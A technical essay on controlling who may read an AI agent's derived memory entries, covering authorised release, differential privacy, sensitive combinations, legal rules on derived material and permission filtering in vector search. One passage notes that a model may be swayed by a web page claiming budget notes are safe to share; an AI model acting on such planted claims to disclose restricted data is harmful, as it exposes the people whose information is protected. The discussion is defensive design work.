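The methods so far loosen restrictions automatically. A *release* is an authorised decision to make a derived entry less restricted than the inheritance rule requires. The security literature calls this declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, classify releases by what is released, who releases it, where in the system, and when. For the planning note n, a release to Omar might specify the following.

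| Question | Release of n to Omar |
|---|---|
| What? | The current version of n, which gives the total cost of the pay rises but no individual salary |
| Who? | Alice, if the company has put her in charge of who may read D |
| Where? | In a release service that runs outside the model and logs each decision |
| When? | After the board has approved the budget |

Omar may already read B, so sharing n with him needs authority only over D. Sharing n with Hana would need authority over B instead. Control over who can read D would not let Alice keep n after 30 June, because the deletion date is a separate restriction.

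The "what" can have an exact definition. Let q(D) be the fact that the company is willing to reveal, in this case the total cost, and let e(D) be the entry that the agent would write from a given version of the memo. The entry reveals no more about the memo than q if, for any two versions D₁ and D₂,

q(D₁) = q(D₂) implies e(D₁) = e(D₂)

with everything else held constant. If two memos divide the same total differently among the staff, the agent must write the same note from both. Because a language model chooses words partly at random, the condition for an agent is that every possible note must be equally likely under both memos.

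Answering only one of the four questions leaves gaps. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. The rule limits how many digits the shop reveals each time but not who chooses them, so an attacker who asks for four new digits with each purchase has all sixteen after four purchases.

The model that wrote an entry should not be the one to release it. It has read the restricted text, and may also have read a web page where someone has written that budget notes are safe to share. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a standard called robust declassification, under which an attacker who can interfere with a system learns no more than one who only watches it. A model that can be swayed by what it reads cannot guarantee this. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the related point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a retrieved document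 can supply facts for a decision without having authority to approve disclosure.

The model's decisions could also reveal what it read. If it released notes only about people whose pay was rising, Omar could identify those people by checking which notes he could open. The model is also likely to repeat its own mistakes. If it treated "Bob moves up two pay grades" as acceptable to write, it will probably release that note too.

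The model can still propose a release or suggest safer wording. But people who must approve every proposal may stop reading carefully, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Routine releases therefore need fixed rules that software can apply, and people should decide the rest.

### Testing whether an entry depends on one source

A fixed rule could release entries that hardly depend on any one source. *Differential privacy* makes this idea precise. Let M be the procedure that produces an entry from a collection of sources. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two collections X and X′ that differ by the presence of one source, and any set S of possible entries,

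P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S)

When ε is small, adding or removing one source barely changes the probability of any result.

Suppose an agent counts how many of 1,000 personnel files record a pay rise and finds 212. The exact count fails the test because if Omar knows that the count was 211 before Bob's file was added, he knows that Bob got a rise. The usual solution is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is enough because one file changes the count by at most 1. With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so the recorded count might be 205 or 224. Someone who thought Bob had an even chance of a rise could be at most 52.5% sure that he got one after seeing the entry.

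Anything the agent later writes from the noisy count has the same guarantee, as long as the agent doesn't go back to the files. The count and these later entries therefore don't need the files' reading restrictions. This helps most where label creep is worst, in entries drawn from many files, because noise of 14 makes little difference to a count over 1,000 files but would make a count over four meaningless.

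The guarantee weakens with more counts or when more files reflect the same fact. Ten separate counts with ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 1, which could make the same person 73% sure. If 20 files reflect Bob's pay rise, a single count has an effective ε of 2 for that fact, which could make the person 88% sure.

An entry derived from many files may still need to be as restricted as its sources, because a summary of 1,000 files can quote one of them word for word. Differential privacy protects only what is particular to one source. If all 1,000 files mention a secret plan to close the Leeds office, a noisy count of the files that mention it will still reveal the plan.

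An entry can also fail the test and still be safe to release. "Alice likes short paragraphs", learned from her private diary, depends entirely on one source but reveals almost nothing about what she wrote there. Alice could let the agent choose from fixed settings, such as short or long paragraphs and a formal or informal tone. Those two choices can reveal at most two bits of information about the diary. Free text is riskier because the agent might include private details, as in "prefers a gentle tone since the divorce".

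A redacted summary needs a different check, because removing the salaries from s could leave the sentence about Bob's pay grades, which also reveals his salary. The definition of "what" suggests changing the salaries in D, along with any grades that depend on them, producing the redacted summary again, and checking whether it differs by more than chance variation in wording. It is safer to remove the salaries and anything that implies them from D before the model reads it. The software must also compute a new embedding from the redacted text, because the old vector still reflects the original.

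A yes-or-no answer about one document cannot be both useful and strongly differentially private. The best differentially private method gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 52.5% for ε = 0.1, little better than a coin toss. Someone with authority over D therefore has to decide whether to allow the question. They should decide without looking at the answer, because refusing only when the answer is yes would reveal it.

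### Harmless items that become sensitive together

The inheritance rule can also restrict an entry too little. Suppose every manager may see the total monthly pay of each team. In March, one team's total is 41,200. In April, Bob joins, nothing else changes, and the total is 47,400. An agent that reads both totals can write "Bob earns 6,200 a month". Both sources are open to all managers, so under the rule this entry is too, although only Alice and Hana may see individual salaries.

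To cover such cases, an operator could list sensitive combinations and give each its own readers. If the sources behind an entry e include a listed combination K, the entry's readers become

R(e) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₖ) ∩ R(K)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the entry's sources, and R(K) would be Alice and Hana.

The software needs the entry's full lineage to apply this rule. If the agent puts the two totals in separate notes, both notes will have the label "all managers". When the agent later combines them, the labels won't show that the totals together reveal a salary. A system that loosens an entry's label because a source had little influence should therefore still keep that source in the entry's lineage.

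No operator can list every combination of items, because a collection of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. An operator could instead check what the finished entry reveals. The company could restrict any entry that states a named person's salary to D's readers, whatever its sources. This would also cover the note that the agent wrote from Bob's own message. A model would have to recognise such entries and would miss some, but those would keep the restrictions they inherited.

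Releases can combine in the same way. If Alice gives Omar the total cost of the pay rises, and later the total for everyone except Bob, Omar can subtract the second from the first to find the cost of Bob's rise. The release service therefore has to compare each request with what the same person has already received.

Restricting the agent's note is useful even though any manager could work out its contents by subtracting the March total from the April one. Few managers would do this for every team every month, but an agent can do it in minutes and save the results where a search for "Bob's salary" will find them. Governments use similar reasoning when they classify a compilation of unclassified facts. If individual salaries need firm protection, though, the company also has to restrict the team totals, because anyone who can see both months' totals can still do the subtraction.

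## How the law treats material derived from a protected document

A company can decide how far its own restrictions extend, but laws and contracts also restrict documents, and each has its own test for derived material. Four bodies of rules are likely to matter for the documents an agent reads.

| Rules | What they protect | Which derived material they cover |
|---|---|---|
| US classified information | Information whose disclosure could damage national security | Anything that contains or reveals the information |
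| Confidentiality agreements | Information that one party gives another | Notes that contain or reflect the information, and sometimes anything based on it |
| EU data protection | People | Any information about an identifiable person, whatever document it came from |
| Copyright | An author's wording, images or music | Copies and adaptations, but not the facts |

Most of these rules predate AI agents, so applying them to a vector takes interpretation.

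### Classified information in the United States

The US government's rules for classified documents come closest to the inheritance rule. They are based on *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) helps administer. The order still governed classification in September 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* urged Congress to set the rules by statute instead. The marking rules are in federal regulations and were in force in August 2026, according to *Identification and Markings* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of those regulations.

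An official with special authority makes the original decision to classify information. Anyone who later incorporates, paraphrases or restates that information, or generates it "in new form", must respect the decision and carry the markings over to the new document. This step is called derivative classification, and it requires no authority to classify. Federal regulations apply the same approach to government contractors.

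Derivative classification decisions far outnumber original ones. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, ISOO reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, ISOO then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. The Institute also argues that the government classifies far too much, so inherited markings can spread unnecessary classification to new documents.

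A notice from CDSE (2012), a US defence training centre, lists three concepts for derivative classification: "contained in", "revealed by" and compilation. In the running example, "Bob's salary rises to 74,000" contains the memo's information, while "Bob moves up two pay grades" reveals it without stating it. Both concepts are versions of the content test, under which the note about Alice's lunch would stay unclassified even though the agent wrote it with D in its prompt.

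Suppose instead that D and B are government documents, since the government can't classify a private company's salary memo. D is Secret until 2035, and B is Confidential, a lower level, until 2030. All of D's content is Secret, and n uses information from B.

| Entry | Likely marking |
|---|---|
| v | Secret until 2035, if someone could recover secret information from it |
| s | Secret until 2035 |
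| f | Secret until 2035 |
| n | Secret until 2035 if it contains or reveals anything secret from s; otherwise Confidential until 2030 |

The entry for v is the least certain. The order defines a document as recorded information in any medium, and "in new form" is broad enough to include a list of numbers. But derivative classification concerns information, so whether v is classified may depend on what someone could recover from it. An official who is unsure has good reason to protect v like D.

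When a document draws on several classified sources, the writer lists them all and applies the highest classification level of the information included and the longest duration among the sources. The longest duration is the strictest because it keeps the information secret for longer. Deletion deadlines also follow the strictest source, but an entry inherits the earliest date because that removes the information soonest.

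The regulations also require writers to mark each paragraph separately, so one secret sentence doesn't make the surrounding paragraphs secret. The document as a whole takes the highest level of any paragraph in it. A paragraph in n that draws only on B would stay Confidential, so someone could extract it for a reader who has no access to Secret material. When only a small part of a document is classified, the order requires the writer to put that part in a separate addendum if practicable. An agent could similarly split its notes and store the classified part separately.

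The government's ranked levels avoid the weakness of Copilot's ranked labels because a reader needs both clearance and a *need to know*, which is a decision that the person requires that particular information for official work. Hana's clearance for Secret documents therefore doesn't entitle her to read a Confidential budget in n.

The rules are stricter for searches of a classified database. If the system can't determine the correct marking for a result, it defaults to the highest classification level of any information in the database and warns users. Nobody may use such a result as a source for derivative classification. This rule would constantly affect an agent that writes notes from search results, unless its vector index kept a marking for each entry.

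The eCFR rules are more lenient about references. A link is marked according to its own text, even if it points to more highly classified material. "See memo D for salaries" would therefore be unclassified unless D's existence or title was classified.

The rules for classified drafts fit an agent's working notes well. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010) requires writers to date working papers, mark and protect them at the highest level of information they contain, and, if appropriate, destroy them once they are no longer needed. Working papers that are kept for more than 180 days, released outside the originating activity or filed permanently need the full markings of a finished document. An agent that moves daily notes into a long-term memory file could easily trigger that requirement.

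Because classification attaches to information, it can also cover entries that did not come from D. Leaked information stays classified, so if Bob leaked the secret figure in a message, the agent's note based on that message would still contain classified information, even though the note's recorded sources would not lead back to the memo.

Under the order, an official making the original classification decision must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs classification, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level. A derivative classifier who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it, but must respect it in the meantime. Declassification, much like the authorised release of a derived entry, requires a decision by the original official, a successor, a supervisor or someone else with delegated authority.

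Compilations are the main exception to simple inheritance. Items that are unclassified individually may be classified together if they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that no item reveals alone. If existing guidance covers the combination, a derivative classifier can apply that guidance. If the combination reveals something new that may need classification, the classifier must refer it to an official with original classification authority. An agent could check its notes against a list of known combinations, but it couldn't legally classify a new one.

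### Confidentiality agreements

Private companies protect information from outsiders mainly by contract. If the company gives D to a pay consultant, whose agent then makes v, s, f and n, the agreement's definition of confidential information largely determines what the consultant may do with them.

Agreements for company takeovers usually address notes, with definitions that typically extend to analyses, summaries and other material the recipient prepares, if it contains, reflects or is based on the information supplied. The fact f *contains* a salary, and the remark about pay grades *reflects* one. A recommendation to offer new recruits less could be *based on* the memo without revealing any figure in it. "Contain" and "reflect" are content tests, while "based on" is closer to a cause test and is the easiest to apply to v, because the software computed v from D.

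Shorter agreements leave more to interpretation. The *Mutual Non-Disclosure Agreement*, a free and widely used standard contract from Common Paper, protects information that the discloser identifies as confidential or that the recipient should reasonably recognise as such. It has no separate clause about notes. It clearly covers s and f, which state the information in words, and any part of n that does so. The parties could argue about whether v, a set of numbers that software may be able to turn back into text, still counts as the information.

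Most agreements exclude information that is public, that the recipient already knew or developed independently, or that came from someone free to share it. If Bob was free to tell the consultant his salary, a note written from his message falls outside the agreement, even though it states the same figure as f. Classified information, by contrast, stays classified however it leaks out. The exclusions also give the consultant a practical reason to log the sources of every entry, because without a log it would be difficult to prove that the figure came from Bob and not from D.

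Agreements also commonly require the recipient to return or destroy the information when the agreement ends or the discloser asks. Takeover agreements often let recipients destroy their own notes instead of handing them over, because the notes would reveal the recipient's negotiating position. An agent's summaries could reveal it too.

The usual exception is for backups. Under Common Paper's form, the recipient may keep information in line with its standard backup or record-retention policies, or as the law requires, but must still keep it confidential. The consultant could therefore delete f from the agent's memory but leave it in last month's backup. A vector index that the agent searches every day is not a backup in the ordinary sense. If the consultant restores the backup, f returns to the live system, where the reason for the exception no longer applies.

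Some technology companies add a *residuals clause* to their confidentiality agreements, which lets the recipient's staff use information they remember without consulting the documents. The typical wording covers information in people's memories, so it would be hard to argue that it also covers an agent's memory. An agent's memory entry is more like an employee's notebook, because it is stored text that software can reproduce exactly.

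### Personal data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The definition doesn't depend on where the information came from, so a memory entry can be personal data even if its source document was public.

The fact f is personal data about Bob, s is personal data if it describes identifiable employees, and the note n is personal data if it gives individual salaries. If n gives only the total cost of pay rises for a large staff, it may not relate to any particular person. But if the team is small, or a second total is available, one person's pay could be easy to calculate.

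Opinions and assessments are harder to classify. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal memos about their cases. The EU Court of Justice held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The analysis concerned how the law applied to their situations, and they could not check it for accuracy as they could check a date of birth.

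In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland asked for a copy of an exam he had failed. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data about him. As the Court later summarised the case in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), it examined the comments' content, purpose and effect. It also found that the comments related to the examiner because they expressed the examiner's opinion.

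It is useful to distinguish an agent's reasoning about a rule from its assessment of a person. "Under the pay policy, grade 6 requires five years' service" is not about Bob, but "Bob performs below his grade" is an assessment of him, much like the examiner's comments. If the agent records "Alice thinks Bob is overpaid", the entry relates to both Alice and Bob. The agent's own assessment of Bob would not become personal data about the agent, because an agent has no data protection rights.

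### Whether a vector is personal data

The 2025 case matters more for v because it concerned data that some holders could link to a person but others perhaps could not. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to comment on a compensation decision. The Board replaced each commenter's name with a random code and passed 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Only the Board could match the codes to names.

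Several people complained that the Board had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The data protection supervisor ruled in their favor, but a lower court annulled that decision in 2023. In September 2025, the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

The Court first held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, so the supervisor did not need to analyse their purpose and effect as well. It then rejected the supervisor's view that coded data are always personal data for everyone merely because somebody holds the key. Such data are personal for a given holder only if that holder has means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the person, taking account of cost, time and technology. A means doesn't count if the law forbids identifying the person or if doing so would take disproportionate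 effort.

The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Rethinking Personal Data* that the Court requires the same reading under the GDPR. The judgment did not concern embeddings, but its reasoning would give roughly these answers for the vectors in the running example.

| Holder | Is the vector personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|
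| The company, which also has D and the chunk's text | Yes, if the chunk is about identifiable people |
| A database company that has only the vector of f and can run the embedding model | Probably, because attacks recover short texts well |
| A database company that has only v, the vector of an 800-token chunk | Unclear, because no experiment has shown how much of such a chunk an attacker could recover |
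| Someone who receives v and can match it to a staff list or a copy of the memo | Yes, if the match identifies someone |

The company therefore can't treat the embedding v as anonymous just because its numbers mean nothing to a human reader. The text stored with v makes clear that v isn't anonymous, and deleting only that text would not change this while the company still had the document D. Once D is also gone, whether v is anonymous depends on what the company could recover from v or match with its other records.

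According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, impersonal data may also become personal when their holder makes them available to someone with the means to identify the person they concern. The data are then personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder. A database company that could not identify anyone from v would therefore still need to consider who might receive a copy.

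The assessment also takes account of technological developments. As attacks on noisy vectors improve, a company that once had good grounds to treat such vectors as anonymous may have to reconsider, even though the vectors haven't changed.

Some duties apply even if the recipient of the data can't identify the people it describes. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Single Resolution Board's duty to tell people about recipients arose when it collected their data, and depended on the Board's own ability to identify them. By the same reasoning, a company that collects personal data and plans to send vectors derived from it to an outside database should name that recipient, or the type of recipient, even if the recipient could never read the vectors.

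Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting the data directly from the model and the risk of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The Opinion concerns trained models, so it applies to embeddings only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since inversion is also a form of extraction, and it would favour testing specifically whether Bob's name and salary can be recovered.

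In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The second point would narrow the Court's approach to transfers and could take some databases of bare vectors outside the GDPR. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. The change would make little difference to the company in the example, which can already identify Bob itself.

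### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain cases, including where the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for, where the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies, and where the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The organisation must erase the data without undue delay, but it can refuse where, for example, another law obliges it to keep the data or it needs them for a legal claim.

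The right to erasure depends on whose data an entry contains, not on whether the entry came from D. Suppose the memo lists 40 employees and only Bob has a valid claim to erasure. The company would have to erase Bob's figure from D, s and any other entry that contains it, including the note the agent wrote from Bob's own message. It could keep entries about the other 39. A log of what came from D would help the company find Bob's data, but it would include entries the company may keep and omit others it must erase.

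The company may also have good reason to refuse part of the request. It needs to know Bob's salary to pay him, and tax law may require it to keep payroll records for years. Those reasons justify keeping the figure in the payroll system, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping it in an agent's memory, where it serves a different purpose and more people may see it.

The company has duties even if Bob asks for nothing. A separate GDPR principle, storage limitation, forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. If the company set D's deadline of 30 June for that reason, the same reason applies to f, and to v for as long as v counts as personal data. A team that wants to keep f until December needs its own justification, and copying the figure into a new file doesn't provide one.

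The right to erasure also has no general exception for backups, unlike many confidentiality agreements. An agreement that lets the consultant keep Bob's salary in a backup releases the consultant only from a duty to the company and can't waive Bob's rights. The company must also tell recipients of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, so it needs a record of where copies of the entries went.

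### Copyright

Copyright protects the way an author expressed something. The company probably owns the copyright in memo D and lets Alice's agent use the text, so copyright questions are more likely to arise with a licensed news article, a consultant's report or a song.

Copyright does little to restrict f, because nobody owns the fact that Bob will earn 74,000. A summary in the agent's own words usually doesn't infringe either, but one that closely follows the original's wording may. The EU Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an 11-word extract can be a partial copy if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The note n could contain everything valuable in both sources without copying a protected sentence from either.

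Whether v counts as a copy is much less clear. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different results, one week apart, on a similar question about the weights of AI models.

The London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concerned photographs that Stability AI had used to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself, which took place outside the United Kingdom, but still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court agreed that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that the model's weights were not one because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

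GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German authors. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple questions (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The court largely ruled for GEMA. It held that copyright law permits neither storing the lyrics in the model's parameters nor reproducing them in its answers (CMS, *GEMA vs. OpenAI*).

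The Munich court was convinced that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The September 2026 version of the summary lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the first court mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU Court of Justice was to clarify related questions.

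The two courts disagree partly about facts. In Munich, simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics, while the London judge found no stored photographs in the weights. But the Munich ruling also takes a broad view of what a copy is. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the purpose of the EU's rules on text and data mining, which allow some copying for automated analysis.

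Neither court ruled on embeddings. Training spreads the influence of millions of works over one set of weights, whereas v comes from one identifiable passage, so it is easier to argue that v is a copy of that passage. But OpenAI's models produced lyrics in answer to ordinary questions, while a vector produces no text until someone runs a separate program to invert it, which weakens the argument.

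If later courts follow the Munich reasoning, they could treat the vector of a single song line as a copy, because existing attacks recover many short texts exactly. An 800-token chunk would be harder to call a copy, since nobody has shown that an attacker could recover its wording. Under the London reasoning, a court would ask whether the vector stores the work at all. A defendant could answer that the vector records only a passage's position relative to others, but this would be less convincing if the claimant could reconstruct the passage in court.

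Whether the vectors count as a copy makes no practical difference in most systems, because those systems also store the chunk's text, which is plainly a copy. It matters when an operator deletes the text but keeps the vectors, for instance so that searches can still point users to a publisher's website after the licence to use its articles has ended. Until higher courts settle what counts as a copy, the safer course is to get permission in the licence to keep the vectors, or to delete them with the text.

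## Enforcing a document's reading permissions in a search index

The rule that v has the same readers as D takes effect only when the search software enforces it. A vector index ranks entries by similarity alone, so if Omar asks what Bob will earn, it ranks the vectors made from the salary memo first, whether or not he may read it. The software therefore has to check who is asking and what that person may read before it builds the prompt. It can copy D's list of readers into the index when it stores the vectors, or check D's permissions at each search.

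### Copying the permissions into the index

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system of the first kind, which engineers built for a customer that wanted briefings from sensitive SharePoint files. It works as follows:

1. A SharePoint administrator gives the indexing program access to one site at a time. The program can read nothing else.
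2. The program fetches each document and its permissions. SharePoint files often inherit permissions from a folder or site, so the program works out the final list of users and groups for each document.
3. It records people and groups by permanent identifiers, because names and email addresses change.
4. It stores the text in the index with two extra fields, one for the allowed users and one for the allowed groups.
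5. When someone searches, the software adds a filter that admits an entry only if its lists contain that person or one of that person's groups.

Each chunk of D would carry the list {Alice, Hana}, so the filter would exclude them all from Omar's searches. Small coding errors can break such a filter. Microsoft's published sample joins the group identifiers into a single string, but its filter requires a list, so group permissions would not work until a developer changed either the string or the filter.

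### Checking at each query

OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* describes the second approach. OpenFGA is an open-source permissions service that stores short statements, such as "Beth can view the engineering folder" and "the roadmap is in the engineering folder". It combines these statements using rules the developer writes, such as "anyone who can view a folder can view the documents in it".

The search software can run the search first, then send the service the identifiers of the documents it found and learn whether the person may view each one. Or it can first ask the service for every document the person may view and give the vector database that list as a filter. OpenFGA recommends checking after the search when people may read most of the collection, and before it when they may read only a little.

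The folder rule is unsafe for an entry with several sources. If a developer recorded D and budget sheet B as two "folders" containing the planning note n, anyone who could view either one could view n. Hana could then read the budget and Omar could read the salaries. Under the inheritance rule, the software has to check separately whether the person can view D and whether they can view B, and show n only if they can view both.

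### When Hana loses access

Suppose the company removes Hana from D's list of readers on Monday, and the indexing program runs every Friday. On Tuesday she asks the agent about next year's salaries.

| Where the software looks for permissions | Tuesday | After Friday's run |
|---|---|---|
| Lists copied into the index | Hana gets the salaries | Blocked |
| OpenFGA, where the company itself manages D's permissions | Blocked | Blocked |
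| OpenFGA, with permissions copied from SharePoint every Friday | Hana gets the salaries | Blocked |

A check at query time can still use outdated permissions. OpenFGA's guide tells developers whose documents are stored in an outside system to keep the permissions in sync with that system, so a delay in updating the index can be replaced by a delay in updating the permissions service.

Microsoft acknowledges the problem and suggests running the program more often for sensitive content, or having SharePoint trigger a run when permissions change. Its customer accepted a limited delay. If changes happen at random times, the old permissions stay in place for an average of three and a half days with weekly runs, or half an hour with hourly runs.

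Granting access through groups can shorten the delay. If Hana could open D only because she belonged to a payroll group, removing her from the group would take effect on Monday, provided the software looked up her current groups at each search. The stored list would still include the group, but Hana would no longer be a member.

Friday's run does not correct the summary s or the fact f, because the agent wrote them and they are not SharePoint files. If the agent copied D's readers into s when it wrote the summary, Hana stays on that list indefinitely. It is safer to store the identifiers of each entry's sources and check at each search whether the person may read those sources. A change to D's permissions then applies to s, f and n at the same time.

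The database can add its own delay, though usually a short one. *Beyond Similarity Search* measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updates to an entry's metadata and its vector in a system that stored the two separately. But *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which tested ways of withdrawing poisoned entries, found that immediately after a withdrawal, the filter inside the index of Milvus Lite, a small vector database, still let withdrawn entries through in about 29% to 48% of test searches. A check on the results after the search let none through, so a second check is useful even when the index has already filtered.

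### Filtering before and after ranking

The order of filtering and ranking determines which permitted material the search finds. Suppose Omar asks "How much more will the company spend on pay next year?" and the prompt has room for five entries. He is allowed to read B and the staff notice, but nothing made from D. The ten entries most similar to his question, in order, are as follows.

| Rank | Entry | May Omar read it? |
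|---|---|---|
| 1 | n, the planning note | No |
| 2 | s, the summary of D | No |
| 3 | v, a chunk of D | No |
| 4 | f, Bob's new salary | No |
| 5 | Another chunk of D | No |
| 6 | The pay total in B | Yes |
| 7 | The staff notice on pay rises | Yes |
| 8 | Another chunk of B | Yes |
| 9 | A third chunk of D | No |
| 10 | The travel budget | Yes |

Without a filter, the search returns five entries, none of which Omar may read. If the software takes the top five and then filters, he gets nothing, although the entry in sixth place answers his question. If it takes the top ten and then filters, he gets four entries. If it filters before ranking, he gets those four and the next permitted entry.

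OpenFGA suggests fetching two to three times as many candidates as the prompt needs. A more careful estimate is the number needed divided by the share of the index that the person may read. If the prompt needs five entries and Omar may read 60% of the index, that gives 5/0.6, or about nine, but he may read only three of the first nine entries in the table. The estimate fails because restricted documents cluster by topic.

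Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, propose a measure of this clustering. They divide the share of permitted entries among the nearest results by the share in the whole index. If r is that ratio, the score is

ρ = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

A score of 0 means that permission is unrelated to the topic. None of the five entries nearest to Omar's question is open to him, so r is 0 and ρ is −1, the lowest possible score. For a question about the canteen, all five might be open, which would make r 1/0.6 and ρ 0.25. The average over all of Omar's questions could look good even if every question about pay failed.

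Filtering after the search can also leak information. If Omar normally gets five passages but one question returns none, he can guess that restricted documents cover the subject. Filtering before the search removes this clue as long as there are enough permitted entries to return five.

Microsoft lists filtering after retrieval as a mistake to avoid, because restricted text has already reached the application by then. OpenFGA calls it the most common approach. They disagree about whether the application should handle restricted text, but both keep it from the model. In a company that already trusts its application server with the whole index, the bigger drawback of filtering after retrieval is probably missing results.

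### Why filtering the answer is too late

Liu rejects the alternative of letting the model read everything and removing secrets from its answer, because redaction cannot undo the model's exposure to the text, and a harmless answer does not prove that the prompt was harmless. Suppose D is in the prompt when Omar asks his question. A filter for salaries would catch "74,000" but probably not "Bob moves up two pay grades". The agent might also write the figure into a memory entry or send it to a tool before the filter checks any answer. If another company runs the model, that company has already received the memo.

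The same argument applies to any part of the system that learns from data or interprets text. Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), which Liu cites, argues that permission checks must come before every such part, because a system that retrieves first exposes forbidden text by design.

### What the measurements show

In Liu's tests of audience-bound memory, the more forbidden memories there were, the more permitted ones they crowded out of the top search results. On questions about facts that had changed over time, ordinary search put 97.4% of the permitted evidence in the top five when no facts about other people competed with it, but only 61.6% when eight did. Checking permissions before ranking prevented this loss.

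Filtering after ranking did as well as filtering first across Liu's full set of questions, because that version ranked 20 entries and needed only five. There were eight forbidden facts, so at least 12 of the 20 entries were permitted. It would have taken 16 forbidden facts to leave fewer than five. The test therefore supports filtering by permission, but doesn't show that filtering first works better than filtering a long list of candidates. The search also matched words, not vectors. Even in the versions that filtered first, forbidden text still contributed to the word statistics used for ranking, so it could slightly influence the order of permitted results.

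Filtering first can be slow or inaccurate in a large vector index, which finds matches by following links between neighbouring vectors. If the search follows links only between permitted vectors, it can get stuck, and if it also passes through forbidden ones, it takes longer. *RACORN* (2026) measured both problems. When only 0.1% of vectors passed the filter, two methods designed for filtered search, ACORN-1 and NaviX, found fewer than 3% of the correct results. An ordinary graph search stayed accurate, but its running time grew in proportion to 1/s, where s is the share of vectors that pass. The paper's new method, RACORN-1, found over 95% of the correct results.

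When only 0.1% of the vectors were permitted, comparing the query with every permitted vector was both the simplest method and the fastest. It was 6 to 238 times as fast as RACORN-1. In an index of a million vectors, it needs only 1,000 comparisons, and its results are exact. The timing assumes that the software already has the list of permitted vectors, which a permissions service could supply. Someone who may read only a handful of restricted files therefore has little reason to accept approximate results.

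Products do not always make that choice. Amanbayev and colleagues tested three widely used systems on film data. Milvus switched to exact search when few entries passed the filter and kept finding the right results. The pgvector extension for the PostgreSQL database often used approximate search even where exact search would have taken about as long and missed nothing. The filters in these tests were numeric conditions, so permissions that follow topics could produce worse results. Filtering after the search reduces speed instead. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), a benchmark of many methods, found that this approach lost speed most quickly as fewer entries passed the filter.

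Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, put a number on the wasted work. Their inflation factor is

λ = (vectors in the index) / (vectors in it that the person may read), rounded up

If Omar may read 200 of 10,000 vectors, λ is 50. A search that would normally keep 50 candidates to find the best five then has to keep 2,500.

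Giving each role its own index avoids this, but the system must store another copy of each vector for every role that may read it. *HONEYBEE* (2025) found that going further and giving every user or combination of roles a separate partition could use over 50 times the storage while less than doubling the speed. Han and colleagues group vectors by exactly which roles may read them, then copy or merge groups within a storage limit. For users with a single role, their main method searched 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier system, and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HONEYBEE. One shared index is still more efficient for people who may read most of the collection.

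Derived entries make grouping harder, because combining sources creates new sets of readers. For example, only Alice may read entry n, although other people may also read each of its two source documents. An agent could write entries from 1,023 combinations of ten differently restricted documents, and many of the resulting groups would hold only a few vectors. Han and colleagues compare the query with every vector in such small groups, which is faster than building an index for each group.

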